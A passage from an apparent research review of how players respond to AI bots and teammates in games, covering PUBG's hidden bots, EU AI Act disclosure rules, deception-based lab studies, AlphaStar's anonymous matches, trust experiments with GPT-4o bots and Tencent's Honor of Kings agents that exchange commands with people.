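For the second step to give players unearned confidence, they have to underestimate how many bots there are or how weak they are, or give themselves too much credit in some other way. Not knowing which opponents are human isn't enough. Suppose a player wins 40 per cent of fights against people and 80 per cent against bots. Over ten fights, three of them against bots, the player should win 7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8, or 5.2 fights. A player who knows that three of the ten were bots learns nothing new from this result, even without knowing which three. But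 a player who thinks there was only one bot will conclude that they win 49 per cent of fights against people, since 9 × 0.49 + 0.8 is about 5.2.

The bots were probably weaker than the University of Florida suggested when it described them as just a little worse than the average player. They killed opponents from an average of 2.7 metres away, closer than 92.5 per cent of the people in the study had averaged before the update. A reviewer for TheSixthAxis, who had encountered them in another version of the game, called them "the world’s most inept bots".

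At launch, the bots could not jump, lean or throw grenades, so an opponent who did any of these had to be human. Some interviewees still said they usually couldn't tell bots from people during a match, though players could identify the bots afterwards in the match records.

PUBG's bots have since changed, so the results may not hold for later versions. One update made them so accurate that the developer had to weaken them with an emergency fix, according to PC Gamer's *PUBG's terrifying bots have been toned back down*.

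### What the mediation analysis can establish

The researchers tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. They used the average distance of a player's kills to represent confidence, and assists to represent responsibility to the team. A player earns an assist by damaging an opponent whom a teammate then kills.

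The version in the appendices concerns how likely people were to leave the game. All the figures are on logarithmic scales:

| Route from bots to leaving | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through kill distance | 0.324 × −0.268 | −0.087 |
| Through assists | 0.034 × −0.494 | −0.017 |
| Everything else | estimated directly | −0.119 |

In each multiplication, the first number is how much the measure rose with exposure to bots, and the second is how strongly the measure was associated with leaving among people with the same exposure. Together, the two measures account for about 47 per cent of the total effect.

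This result is consistent with the proposed mechanism but does not establish it. The study did not vary kill distance experimentally, so players who became keener on the game for another reason might both improve and stay. The calculation also includes weeks when people did not play and so had no kills at any distance. Part of the link between "confidence" and staying may therefore just be the difference between playing and not playing.

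Neither measure shows what players believed, since a player can shoot well without feeling confident or earn assists without feeling responsible for anyone. The researchers could have tested belief directly by asking players how good they thought they were and how many of their victims they thought were human.

### Did matches simply become easier?

People may have played more because winning is fun, whether or not they thought they had beaten a person, which would explain much of the same evidence. The researchers avoided relying on kill counts because easy bots inflate them, but bots that react slowly are also easier to hit from far away, so kill distance could rise even if nobody's skill or confidence did.

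The interviews support both explanations. The ten interviewees had each played at least ten matches with bots and ten without. One was surprised by how clever the bots seemed and said the match did not feel "that different from playing against real people". But another liked bot matches for the "easy kills" after a bad run, and a third felt relaxed because the bots were less challenging. The last two said bot matches built their confidence, even though they knew why they were winning.

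The interviewers also asked whether people would rather keep playing, alone or with friends, after several matches with kills or several without any. All ten chose the matches with kills. They would presumably have given the same answer if the game had labelled every bot.

The researchers did check two other ways bots might have increased play. Matches became roughly a fifth shorter, which would let people fit in more of them, but total playing time still rose. The researchers found no clear change in waiting times, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. Neither check tests whether people played more because they like easier matches.

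The study gives little reason to prefer the explanation about mistaken credit over the simpler one, that the matches were easier. Yang says that an obviously artificial AI can "make the achievement feel less valuable". A direct test would label the bots in half of the matches without changing how they play. A third group facing equally weak human players would show whether it matters that the opponents are artificial.

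### What players did within a match

The study's closest measures of teamwork are its counts of assists and revivals. With bots in the match, people earned more assists, and teammates more often revived them after an opponent had knocked them down. But both counts could rise without any change in how squads cooperate, because fights against weak opponents offer more chances to earn an assist, and a bot that fails to finish off a player leaves more time for a rescue.

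The study does not measure tactics, such as where people landed and how cautiously they moved, or what people said to their squad. It also does not show whether people played differently against an opponent they suspected was a bot, which would be the clearest sign of adaptation. One interviewee reported trying new strategies and weapons in bot matches because there was less pressure. This may be common, but records of playing time cannot show whether it is.

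### Whether players could avoid the bots

The University of Florida points out that players who want human opponents can choose human-only modes. But in 2020, players had to reach level 20 in the game's measure of survival experience before they could enter Ranked, so beginners, whom the bots were meant for, could not use that mode to avoid them.

Ranked also offered only squad matches, which people could enter with fewer than four players. App Trigger (2020) quotes the streamer WackyJacky101, who found it strange that he could no longer play solo matches without bots. The bots arrived on consoles before Ranked did. According to PUBG Lookup's *PUBG responds to BOTS. Brian Corrigan's discussion on Discord*, console players could at first avoid them only in custom games.

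Players who know that a match may contain bots also have little idea how many to expect. In DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games*, the company admitted that some console players were getting matches with 80 per cent bots and said it had not intended this. The number still depends on the map as well as skill. In an August 2026 letter, PUBG's developer acknowledged that letting people pick their map had led to more bots on unpopular maps in several regions. To reduce the number of bots, it cut the available maps from five to three.

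Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, took a similar approach. In September 2019, it announced that it would add bots that "behave similarly to normal players" and appear less often as a player improved. It called them a better path for players to grow in skill (Epic Games, 2019). PC Gamer's *Fortnite is getting skill-based matchmaking and bots* reported that Epic also promised to keep them out of competitive modes. After the bots arrived, GameSpot's *Yes, Fortnite Has Bots Now And No, They Aren't Very Good* still found it unclear when a player was facing one.

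NetEase, the publisher of the team shooter Marvel Rivals, was less open. Robertson wrote in *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts To Make Bot Matches* that NetEase had neither acknowledged nor denied using bots in the game's casual Quickplay mode. Players had worked out that the bots were there, partly from their default costumes. Bevan reported in *Marvel Rivals Hasn't Got Rid Of Bot Players* that the bots then began to act more like people.

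One Marvel Rivals player tested for several days and concluded that bot matches became much more likely after two losses in a row. Dexerto's *Marvel Rivals player proves devs snuck bots into Quickplay matches* reports that the player found six bots facing a team of four people and two bots. If that is right, Marvel Rivals also gave people unlabelled AI teammates, which PUBG's 2020 rules did not allow. The player also found that people could be penalised for leaving these matches early. According to Gaming Amigos, NetEase denied choosing matches to maximise how long people play, but that is a separate question from whether it uses bots.

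### Does the EU AI Act require a label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article does not mention games, and it is uncertain how it applies to an unlabelled opponent.

Whether the Act covers a bot depends on how the bot works. The Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs what to do, and its introductory text excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. An agent trained through self-play would be covered, while a simple scripted bot probably would not. PUBG's bots are hard to classify. Yang, Wang and Qiu describe them as able to learn, but according to The Loadout, the developer describes bots programmed to move, shoot and loot. The developer used data on what people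 carry to decide what the bots should pick up, but it could have put those decisions into handwritten rules.

Exchanging fire with a bot in real time seems direct enough to count as interaction, even if chatbots are a more obvious target of the law. It is less clear how specific the information given to players has to be. The Act requires this information to be clear and provided no later than the first interaction, so identifying the bots in match records afterwards would be too late. A notice before the match that some opponents are bots might be enough, although players would still not know which ones.

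A publisher that doesn't tell players about its bots would have a weaker case, especially if it has trained them to pass as people, because it could not then easily argue that they are obvious. Publishers would not necessarily lose the extra playing time by giving a general notice, because the people in the PUBG study already knew that the game had bots.

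## Experiments that hide or misstate who the partner is

The PUBG researchers couldn't separate the effect of what players believed about their opponents from the effect of easier matches. In a laboratory, a researcher can choose both who the partner is and what to tell the player, and the two don't have to match.

### Separating the label from the partner's play

The full design has four groups. Half the players have a human partner and half have an AI. Within each half, the researcher tells some players their partner is a person and the rest that it is an AI, so two of the four groups are deceived. Suppose the researcher assigns players at random and records how often they rescue a partner in trouble. The invented figures below show rescues as a percentage of the chances players had.

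| | Players hear "person" | Players hear "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | 70 | 58 |
| Partner is an AI | 60 | 44 |

Each row shows the effect of the label for a given partner. Telling players that their partner is an AI lowers the rescue rate by 12 points when the partner is really a person and by 16 when it is an AI, an average of 14. Each column shows the effect of the partner's play under a given label. An AI partner lowers the rate by 10 points when players are told it is a person and by 14 when they are told it is an AI, an average of 12.

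If everyone is told the truth about their partner, an experiment compares only the 70 with the 44. The gap of 26 points is the sum of the two averages, 14 and 12, but it could not be divided into those parts using the data from such an experiment. The Mario Party experiment had this problem. The two effects can also cancel out. If the AI's play raised the rescue rate by 14 points, the comparison would show no difference, even though the label still lowered the rate by 14.

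Many researchers use only the bottom row, in which players meet the same AI twice, introduced once as an AI and once as a person. This guarantees that the partner plays by the same rules each time, but it measures the label's effect only on AI-like play, which is 16 points here rather than 14. It also depends on people believing the lie. If a quarter of them don't, and treat the supposed person as an AI, the measured effect shrinks from 16 points to 12.

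### Blame, protection and sacrifice

In *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011), Merritt and colleagues had 16 people play a team game with a human or artificial teammate. The study covered all four combinations of what the teammate was and what participants believed it was. Participants assigned credit and blame differently depending on their belief, and they misjudged the teammate's skill. The study was qualitative, and 16 people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

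People can also be wrong about how they treat a teammate. In *Protecting artificial team-mates* (2012), Merritt and McGee had 32 people play a cooperative game once with a "presumed" human and once with a declared AI. Players could protect their teammate by yelling at a common enemy, which drew its fire. Most claimed to have done this more for the supposed human, but the game's logs showed that they had done it more for the AI. Interviews and questionnaires about how players treated an AI teammate can therefore get even the direction of the difference wrong.

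In *Closing the Gap*, a master's thesis supervised by McGee, Ong (2014) looked for ways to make people treat human and AI teammates alike. In a game called Defend the Pass, players positioned a teammate before monsters arrived and had to decide whether to sacrifice it. At least 60 students took part, and half of them could see the team's score. Each student played five games with a teammate they were told was human and five with one they were told was an AI, although both were the same program.

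When the score was visible, players protected the supposed human more often than the AI. When it was hidden, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but each version had only about 30 players, so a moderate difference could easily have been missed. Players also still found the choice emotionally harder when they thought the teammate was human. A difference like this can disappear because players treat the AI better or because they treat the human worse, and a designer would presumably want only the former.

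Ong's explanation is that players weigh several aims against each other, and that being a good teammate counts for more when the teammate is a person. He illustrates the method with Capture the Gunner, in which two players take turns to touch an enemy while dodging its bullets. A player can signal to the gunner, which makes the partner's task easier and the player's own more dangerous. Suppose the player gives a weight of 0.5 to the team's score, 0.3 to their own survival and 0.2 to helping the partner. If signalling leaves the score unchanged and raises the help and the danger equally, its value is

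0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.1

and the player keeps quiet. Now suppose the player thinks the partner is human and the last two weights swap. The value becomes +0.1, and the player signals. In the push-or-hold example at the start of this report, a label changed what the person expected the teammate to do. Here it changes how much the player cares, so watching the teammate play well might not undo it.

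If Ong is right, the label should matter less when helping a teammate is also the way to win. He tested this with Return the Ball, a game with a front and a back paddle. In one version, the player chose who got to play. In the other, both paddles contributed, and the front player depended on the back one. The label made less difference in the interdependent version, both to what players chose and to how hard they found the choice.

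Team games contain both kinds of situation. Players compete with their teammates for gold and healing items, and an AI teammate might well get less of these than a human would. But players have little reason to neglect an AI teammate in a fight that needs everyone.

### Whether people enjoy a computer opponent less

Labels also affect enjoyment, although most of the evidence concerns opponents. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared human with computer opponents and combined the results of nine. The measures included ratings of enjoyment, willingness to play again, and physical signs of emotion such as facial muscle activity. Scores were 0.63 standard deviations higher with human opponents (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person facing a human would score higher than about 74 per cent of people facing a computer.

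Ito attributes this to "the mere context of playing against a computer opponent", but the evidence doesn't fully support that. Three of the nine studies told participants the truth about their opponents, so the human and computer opponents may also have played differently. Two of those three supplied 14 of the 25 effects in the analysis, including the largest. Averaging the effects within each study, and then across studies, gives about 0.87 for the three studies without deception and 0.46 for the six with it. Labelling an opponent as a computer probably does reduce enjoyment, but by less than the overall figure suggests.

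The label's effect varies between experiments. In three experiments with a logic game, Yokoi and Nakayachi found that the label made almost no difference to whether people wanted a rematch. In a first-person shooter, the label had much larger effects, of 0.83 and 1.10, on how pleasant people found the game, even though a human controlled the opponent every time.

Ito calls for more research on cooperative play, where the evidence is thinner. Wehbe misled players about their teammates, then interviewed them. Believing their teammates were human could improve players' experience, even though they often couldn't tell which ones were.

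### Whom people take for human

Players on public servers usually have to work out for themselves who is artificial. *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* (2020) tested how well people can do this by adapting Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should try to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The study replaced the conversation with 30 minutes of Don't Starve Together, a wilderness survival game in which players gather food, make tools, and can help, ignore or attack each other. The researchers switched off the chat and told people beforehand that they would have to say whether their companion was human.

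They analysed 66 students who were new to the game, 22 with each kind of companion:

- **Another student**, who was judging them in return.
- **A simple AI** that followed fixed rules. It returned gifts and blows but never started either.
- **A "social" AI** that looked after its own hunger and health and treated its dealings with the player as a game in which each side cooperates or competes. It updated its view of the player from what they did, then simulated possible responses before choosing one.

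Ten of the 22 people with a human companion thought it was human, compared with seven for the social AI and five for the simple one. People distinguished humans from the simple AI with 61 per cent accuracy and from the social AI with 57 per cent, neither clearly better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the social AI was harder to detect, but the two accuracy figures differ by only two people's answers.

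Most people who met a human thought it was an AI. Two-thirds of all participants answered "AI", perhaps because the researchers had suggested the idea to them. Players outside experiments who suspect bots may make the same mistake and treat a human teammate as they would a machine.

The most common cue was a lack of social contact. Twenty-two people mentioned it, including a third of those whose companion was human. One said that a person would surely have tried to find out whether they were hostile or friendly. Participants evidently expected a human companion to be sociable, although many of the human companions were not. Of those who decided their companion was human, 43 per cent mentioned that it had interacted with them, compared with 7 per cent of those who decided it was an AI.

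The social AI approached people more, but a third of its companions called it random or unpredictable, a complaint nobody made about the others. They rated it and human companions about equally as a "real person", but their trust in it averaged 2.4, compared with 4.1 for the humans.

People's actions depended more on how the companion behaved than on what they thought it was. Players stayed more than twice as far from a human companion as from the simple AI, with the social AI in between. Their distance did not clearly depend on which companions they thought were human. The companion's own movements must explain part of the difference, since either party can follow the other or walk away. The researchers also counted who started more interactions, but that comparison is less reliable because an item that a player dropped near an AI counted as a gift to it, while between two humans only items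 handed over directly counted.

The experiment can't show how a label would have affected people, because the researchers let them form their own beliefs from the play they saw. Experienced players might also do better, since they know what people usually do in their game.

### Hidden AI members in a group discussion

Most of the experiments in Hughes and Habli's review paired one person with one AI, and little research covers larger groups. The best evidence on hidden AI members in larger teams comes from outside games.

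Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for ten minutes of typed discussion. The groups ranked equipment for surviving in the cold, debated whom a self-driving car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some groups had one or two AI members, but nobody had told the participants. The AIs wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and took part at irregular intervals. Their instructions made them either supportive or contrarian.

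Afterwards, people correctly identified only 31 per cent of the AI members and mistook 28 per cent of the humans for AIs.

The AI's manner still affected the group. In groups of two people and a contrarian AI, members felt less able to speak freely than in all-human groups, by about 0.67 standard deviations, and independent raters judged the discussion to be worse. A supportive AI raised the quality of the discussion but did not make people feel more able to speak freely. Part of the effect on quality may have come directly from the AI's own messages, since the raters assessed the whole conversation. In the survival task, however, people who had argued with one contrarian AI improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups.

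The experiment varied the AI's behaviour but didn't disclose that it was an AI, so it doesn't show whether disclosure would have softened the contrarian's effect or made it worse. The result most likely to carry over to games is that an AI teammate's tone can affect the team even when nobody knows it is artificial. This applies only to games where the AI can speak or type. Players also see how their teammates move and fight, which may reveal an AI sooner or distract people from its tone. A shared score also gives players an immediate reason to forgive a rude teammate who helps them win.

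### AlphaStar's anonymous games

In July 2019, DeepMind began testing an AI called AlphaStar on the public ranked ladder of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies. The matches were one against one, so they involved no teamwork, and AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were facing it. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had announced that AlphaStar would play a small number of matches in Europe, anonymously and only against people who had opted in through the game's menu. Players could withdraw at any time, and the results would count towards their ratings as usual.

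These players had agreed that they might face an AI, without knowing when. They gave more consent than the participants in the three-person groups had given before taking part, and nobody had to lie to them about any particular opponent. The arrangement also kept most of the uncertainty about whether an opponent was human. Suppose one match in 100 is against AlphaStar, and a player notices a habit that is 20 times as common in AlphaStar's play as in human play. The chance that the opponent is AlphaStar rises only to about 17 per cent, so the player should still prepare for a human.

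Anonymity suited DeepMind's aim of measuring how strong AlphaStar was against people playing normally. That October, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. At OpenAI's Dota 2 event, where players knew they were facing an AI, teams looked for tricks that worked only against it. We can't tell from AlphaStar's rating how it would have fared against opponents who knew what they were facing and could keep trying. The test also didn't measure how people were affected by being unsure whether their opponent was an AI. Those who opted in may have been unusually curious about AI, and some could have changed their play whenever they grew suspicious.

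### Simulated players and superhuman opponents

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, point out that developers sometimes limit an AI's speed, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, but rarely ask whether calling an AI superhuman changes how fair people think it is. Their StarCraft II experiment examines this question, so it concerns what players are told about an AI's ability rather than whether they know it is an AI.

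The researchers got most of their results from simulated players. They wrote descriptions of novices and experts, including their habits and biases, and had Google's language model Gemini answer as these characters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the simulated novices rated the AI's fairness at 1.85 when they were not told it was superhuman and 3.65 when they were. For simulated experts, the rating rose from 1.55 to 3.45.

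Thirty-two real people also played, and their fairness ratings went the other way:

| Real players | Superhuman AI, not disclosed | Superhuman AI, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Intermediate players | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Experts | 3.75 | 3.00 |

The real players' ratings are weak evidence, because the researchers divided 32 people among nine combinations of skill and condition, fewer than four in each on average. But they are a good reason not to treat the simulated ratings as evidence about people. Every simulated expert who received no disclosure gave the AI the maximum score for toxicity, and real experts would be unlikely to agree so completely. The paper's text and results table also differ on whether those experts faced a human-level or a superhuman AI.

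Trust ratings matched the simulations more closely. Real novices and experts trusted the AI more when they knew it was superhuman, though intermediate players trusted it less. A player may find a superhuman opponent unfair and still rate it highly on trust, because "trust" here included wanting a rematch or wanting to learn from the AI's play.

Even with more people, the design would not isolate the effect of the label. The AI's chat messages mentioned its superhuman speed only when the researchers had disclosed it, so players in that condition also faced a more boastful opponent. Chua and colleagues describe the simulated results as preliminary, and claims that disclosure makes experts give up on winning should be treated the same way.

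### How long a label matters

An AI label might put people off a good partner only until they have seen how the partner behaves. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 participants in total, that tested this over repeated choices.

In each round, one player, the selector, could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to give back. Before deciding, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their replies. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the pairings changed every round.

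When identities were hidden in the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for humans. Bots also wrote much longer replies, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. Yet selectors chose bots 41 per cent of the time and humans 45 per cent. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans. They overestimated humans because the bots had been generous, and underestimated bots because the humans had returned so little.

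Everyone in the second experiment was told that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw labels showing which ones were. In the labelled groups, selectors at first chose bots 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent, even though they expected bots to return at least as much as humans. This resembles Ong's account of teammates, since the label changed what people chose without making them expect a worse result. In the second half of the game, the preference reversed, and selectors chose bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent.

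A third experiment nearly doubled the number of rounds, to 18. The marked bots again started behind the humans and later overtook them. This time the unmarked bots also overtook the humans, but selectors in those groups increasingly kept their points instead of investing them. People may stop investing in partners when they can't tell good ones from bad ones.

A lasting label can therefore help a good AI, because it lets people connect their experiences with the kind of partner they had. It should also teach people to avoid a bad one. This probably carries over to games where people get new teammates every match, as in most public MOBA matches. It also suggests that short sessions with a labelled AI, like many of the experiments in this report, may catch people when they are most reluctant to work with it.

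But players in a team game would learn much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues showed selectors how many points each candidate had decided to return, whereas a MOBA player sees mainly whether a team of five won or lost. Suppose an AI teammate raises the team's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. A player who looked only at results would need about 800 matches with each kind of teammate to distinguish the difference clearly from luck. Most players will have made up their minds long before that, based on what they can see directly, such as whether the teammate came to help when they called.

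## Honor of Kings: giving agents commands and training them to help people

Most of the AI teammates described so far could not come when a person called because they could not receive messages. Researchers at Tencent, the Chinese company behind the mobile MOBA Honor of Kings, tried two ways of making agents more useful to their human teammates. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, let people and agents send each other commands. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to help with players' individual goals as well as to win.

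CGTN (2025) reported that Honor of Kings had more than 139 million daily players in China. Tencent's agents were already very strong opponents. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the company's 2020 system won 95.2 per cent of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players. But the agents' plans differed a lot from people's, and human teammates could not ask them to change plans.

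### What a command contains

Players in Honor of Kings can drag a signal onto a small map to show teammates where to go. Gao and colleagues converted these signals into meta-commands, which consist of a location, something to do there and a time limit. The location is one of 144 squares on the map. The time limit is always 20 seconds, because expert players completed about 80 per cent of their plans within that time.

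When an agent accepts a person's command, it uses only the location and the time limit. The system drops the requested action because the researchers considered it impossible to design a separate reward for every action a player might request. The agent instead does whatever it has learned works best at that location. A player who signals an attack on the dragon, a monster that both teams want to kill, is therefore only asking the agent to be at the dragon's square within the next 20 seconds.

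### How the agents learned to use commands

Training had three stages:

1. **Producing commands.** The researchers took recordings of matches by the top 1 per cent of players. They picked moments at random, looked up where each player was and what they were doing 20 seconds later, and treated that as the command for the earlier moment. A network then learned to predict these commands from the state of the game.
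2. **Carrying them out.** Starting from Wukong, Tencent's strongest agent, the researchers added a reward for approaching the commanded location. It equals the distance before a step minus the distance after it, so an agent that goes from ten squares away to nine earns 1, and one that turns back loses 1. The agents still earned their usual rewards for things like kills and destroyed towers.
3. **Choosing between them.** A third network, the selector, learned to estimate how much reward an agent would earn by following each command it had received. The agents practised by playing against each other and sending commands to their teammates.

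The recordings showed where experts later moved but contained no actual requests. The agents therefore learned where experts go, which may not be what experts would ask of a teammate.

In the second stage, the researchers had to balance obedience against winning. When the reward for approaching the location was large enough, agents completed nearly all their commands but won far fewer games, partly because some commands got them killed. The researchers chose a reward weight at which agents completed 82 per cent of commands and still won about half their games against Tencent's best earlier agents.

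The selector scores a command over its 20 seconds as

*R* = (rewards on the way) + 2 × (rewards after arriving)

It also accounts for the rewards expected in later 20-second periods. Rewards after arrival count double because going to the dragon is pointless if there is no time left to kill it.

### One command from signal to action

Suppose a person drags an attack signal onto the dragon. The system converts it into a command and sends it to all four agents, each of which also has its own plan. This invented example leaves out later periods.

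One agent is five seconds away. It can expect a reward of 0.1 on the way and 1.2 after arriving, so the command is worth 0.1 + 2 × 1.2, or 2.5. Its own plan, to clear enemy soldiers from a nearby lane, is worth 1.5, so it goes to the dragon. Another agent is 17 seconds away and could earn only 0.2 after arriving. The command is worth 0.1 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.5, to this agent, and it keeps to its own plan. After 20 seconds, both agents choose again.

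Agents also send commands to people. Every 20 seconds, the system picks a person on the team, uses the selector to score the agents' current commands from that person's position, and displays the best one as an ordinary map signal, which the person can follow or ignore.

### Thirty players with three types of agent

The game's provider recruited 30 people with more than three years' experience, 15 from the top 1 per cent of players and 15 from the top 30 per cent. Everyone played 20 matches with four agents as teammates. The top players also played ten matches in teams with two people and ten in teams with three. The opponents were always five agents that did not communicate. The researchers slowed all agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring their ability closer to top players'.

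People played with three types of agent. "Silent" agents neither sent nor followed commands, "random" agents picked a command at random, and "selector" agents used the full system. All three types could control a hero equally well, so the experiment is a much better test of coordination than the Quake III and Dota 2 events, where skill and teamwork were hard to separate.

| Mixed team | Silent agents | Random agents | Selector agents |
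|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% won | 5% won | 37% won |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% won | 28% won | 54% won |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% won | 18% won | 39% won |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% won | 3% won | 18% won |

If people split their 20 matches evenly among the three types, each figure in the first two rows comes from about 100 matches. Across those two rows, teams won 45.5 per cent of matches with selector agents and 32.5 per cent with silent ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be from about 4 to 22 percentage points.

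The experiment does not show which direction of communication helped. Agents could not send commands to each other, so the improvement must have come from their exchanges with people. The teams may have won more because the agents followed people's commands, or because people played better when the agents, which were very strong players, told them where to go. The second explanation is plausible for the weaker group, whose win rate rose by more than half. A version in which only people could send commands would have separated these explanations.

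Commands also didn't prevent a steep decline in win rate as more people joined the team. Five silent agents would win half their matches against five others, and replacing one with a top player lowered this to 42 per cent. If skills added up, as the rating system in the Quake experiment assumed, teams with two and three top players should have won about 34 and 28 per cent, but they won 26 and 8 per cent. Either the teams lost something besides individual skill, or skills don't simply add up in this game. The selector agents' teams declined almost as steeply.

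### How often people and agents followed commands

Selector agents followed 73 per cent of the commands they received from top players and 61 per cent of those from the weaker group. Top players followed 79 per cent of the selector agents' commands, and weaker players followed 73 per cent. Gao and colleagues compare these figures with the 75 per cent of commands that top players followed from one another, and conclude that the selector assigns value to commands much as experts do.

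People sometimes follow a command because they were already going where it sends them. The random agents give a rough idea of how often this happens, since people followed 36 to 41 per cent of their commands, though some of those cases may have been attempts to cooperate. A follow rate of 79 per cent therefore doesn't mean that commands changed what people did 79 per cent of the time. Sensible commands are also more likely than random ones to match a plan the person already has.

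After each match, participants rated their AI teammates from 1 to 5. The selector agents averaged 4.3 overall among weaker players and 4.5 among top players, compared with 2.7 and 2.5 for the silent agents and 1.3 and 1.2 for the random agents. People thought the random agents responded to commands slightly better than the silent ones did but still rated the silent ones higher overall, so an AI teammate that follows commands without judging them may be worse than one that follows none.

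Winning more matches can explain little of the selector agents' lead in ratings over the silent ones in Honor of Kings. People who have just won may rate a teammate more generously. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), which covers 21 games played with an AI teammate, winners gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, compared with 2.44 from everyone else. But even if a win added a whole point to a rating, winning 13 per cent more matches would raise the average by only 0.13, and the selector agents led by at least 1.6.

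### What players want besides winning

The agents that exchanged commands still aimed only to win. For the 2024 study, Gao and colleagues first asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. Each could vote for up to five of eight suggested goals or add others. The most popular goal was a high MVP score, which measures a player's individual performance. The rest of the top five were winning, taking part in team fights, collecting resources, and achieving "highlights", such as killing two enemies in quick succession.

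More players included a high MVP score among their five choices than included winning. The researchers say that players rated the MVP score above winning, but players did not rank their choices, so someone could vote for both and care far more about winning.

The researchers turned the four personal goals into points. A kill or an assist earned the person 1 point, a death subtracted 1, and a highlight earned an extra 2. Certain resources were worth 1 each, and there were smaller or continuous rewards for things like damage and health. Rewarding agents whenever the person earned points would have been the simplest method, but it could have credited an agent for a kill that the person would have made without it.

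### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

The researchers' solution was to estimate what a person would achieve with ordinary agents and reward the new agents for improving on that. Training with real people would have taken too long, so another AI, with the skill of a top player, stood in for the person. It first played alongside Wukong agents while a network learned to predict how many personal points it would go on to earn from any situation. The researchers then trained new agents using the gain

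Δ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*₀(*s*)

Here *Q* is the number of points the person can expect if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*₀ is the number they could expect in that situation with Wukong agents. The baseline is therefore what people would achieve beside teammates trained only to win, rather than what they would achieve alone.

Training makes an action more or less likely according to

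*A* + 2 × (Δ − Δ̄)

The first term, *A*, is how much better than average the action is for the agent's original task. The other new term, Δ̄, is the average of the positive gains available in the situation.

Suppose a person can expect 3 points with Wukong agents, and a new agent is equally likely to take any of three actions. Two of the actions bring positive gains of 2 and 1, so Δ̄ is their average, 1.5.

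| Agent's action | Person's expected points | Δ | Δ − Δ̄ | *A* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the person into a fight | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leave a monster for the person | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Take the monster itself | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.4 | −3.6 |

Training would make the agent escort the person more often, even though taking the monster is best for its original task. Leaving the monster also helps the person, but the agent would do this less often because escorting helps more.

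Half of the agents' training took place in teams without the stand-in, so that the agents would not forget how to win. The researchers also trained other agents that received the person's points directly, without the calculation of gain. These agents followed the stand-in for entire matches and won so rarely that the researchers did not test them with people.

Gao and colleagues' explanation for this failure, that agents got credit for what the person achieved unaided, seems incomplete. In the example, the calculation subtracts 3 and then 1.5 from the person's points whichever action the agent takes, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. In theory, such a subtraction makes training steadier without changing which actions it favours on average. The agents rewarded directly also had such a baseline, which was what the person could expect with the agents as they currently played.

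The change of baseline may still matter in practice, because the training method limits how far each update can go. The researchers also mention filtering out actions that bring no gain, which would make a real difference, but their formula for updating the agent doesn't include that step. Their version worked much better in simulated matches, but the results don't clearly show why.

### Better personal results and slightly fewer wins

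Another test compared the new agents with Wukong, using 15 players from the top 1 per cent and 15 from the top 30 per cent. Each person played 20 matches alongside four agents of one type or the other. The opponents were four Wukong agents and the AI that had stood in for a person.

| | Top-30% players with Wukong | Top-30% players with new agents | Top-1% players with Wukong | Top-1% players with new agents |
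|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation rate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Resources | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |

With the new agents, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than top players did with Wukong. But they won only 30 per cent of their matches, compared with 52 per cent for those top players, so they were not playing like experts. Much of the improvement probably came from opportunities the agents gave them. In one match the researchers describe, a new agent left a monster for the person, whereas a Wukong agent competed for it. In Flathmann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people stopped improving as an AI teammate took more influence over shared resources.

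The drop in wins is less certain than the improvement in personal results. The percentages fit an even split, with 150 matches for each combination of skill level and agent. Overall, people won 43 per cent of matches with Wukong and 38 per cent with the new agents, a gap that could easily be luck. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of 3. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations, where each type of agent played 10,000 matches, so the new agents probably do reduce wins slightly.

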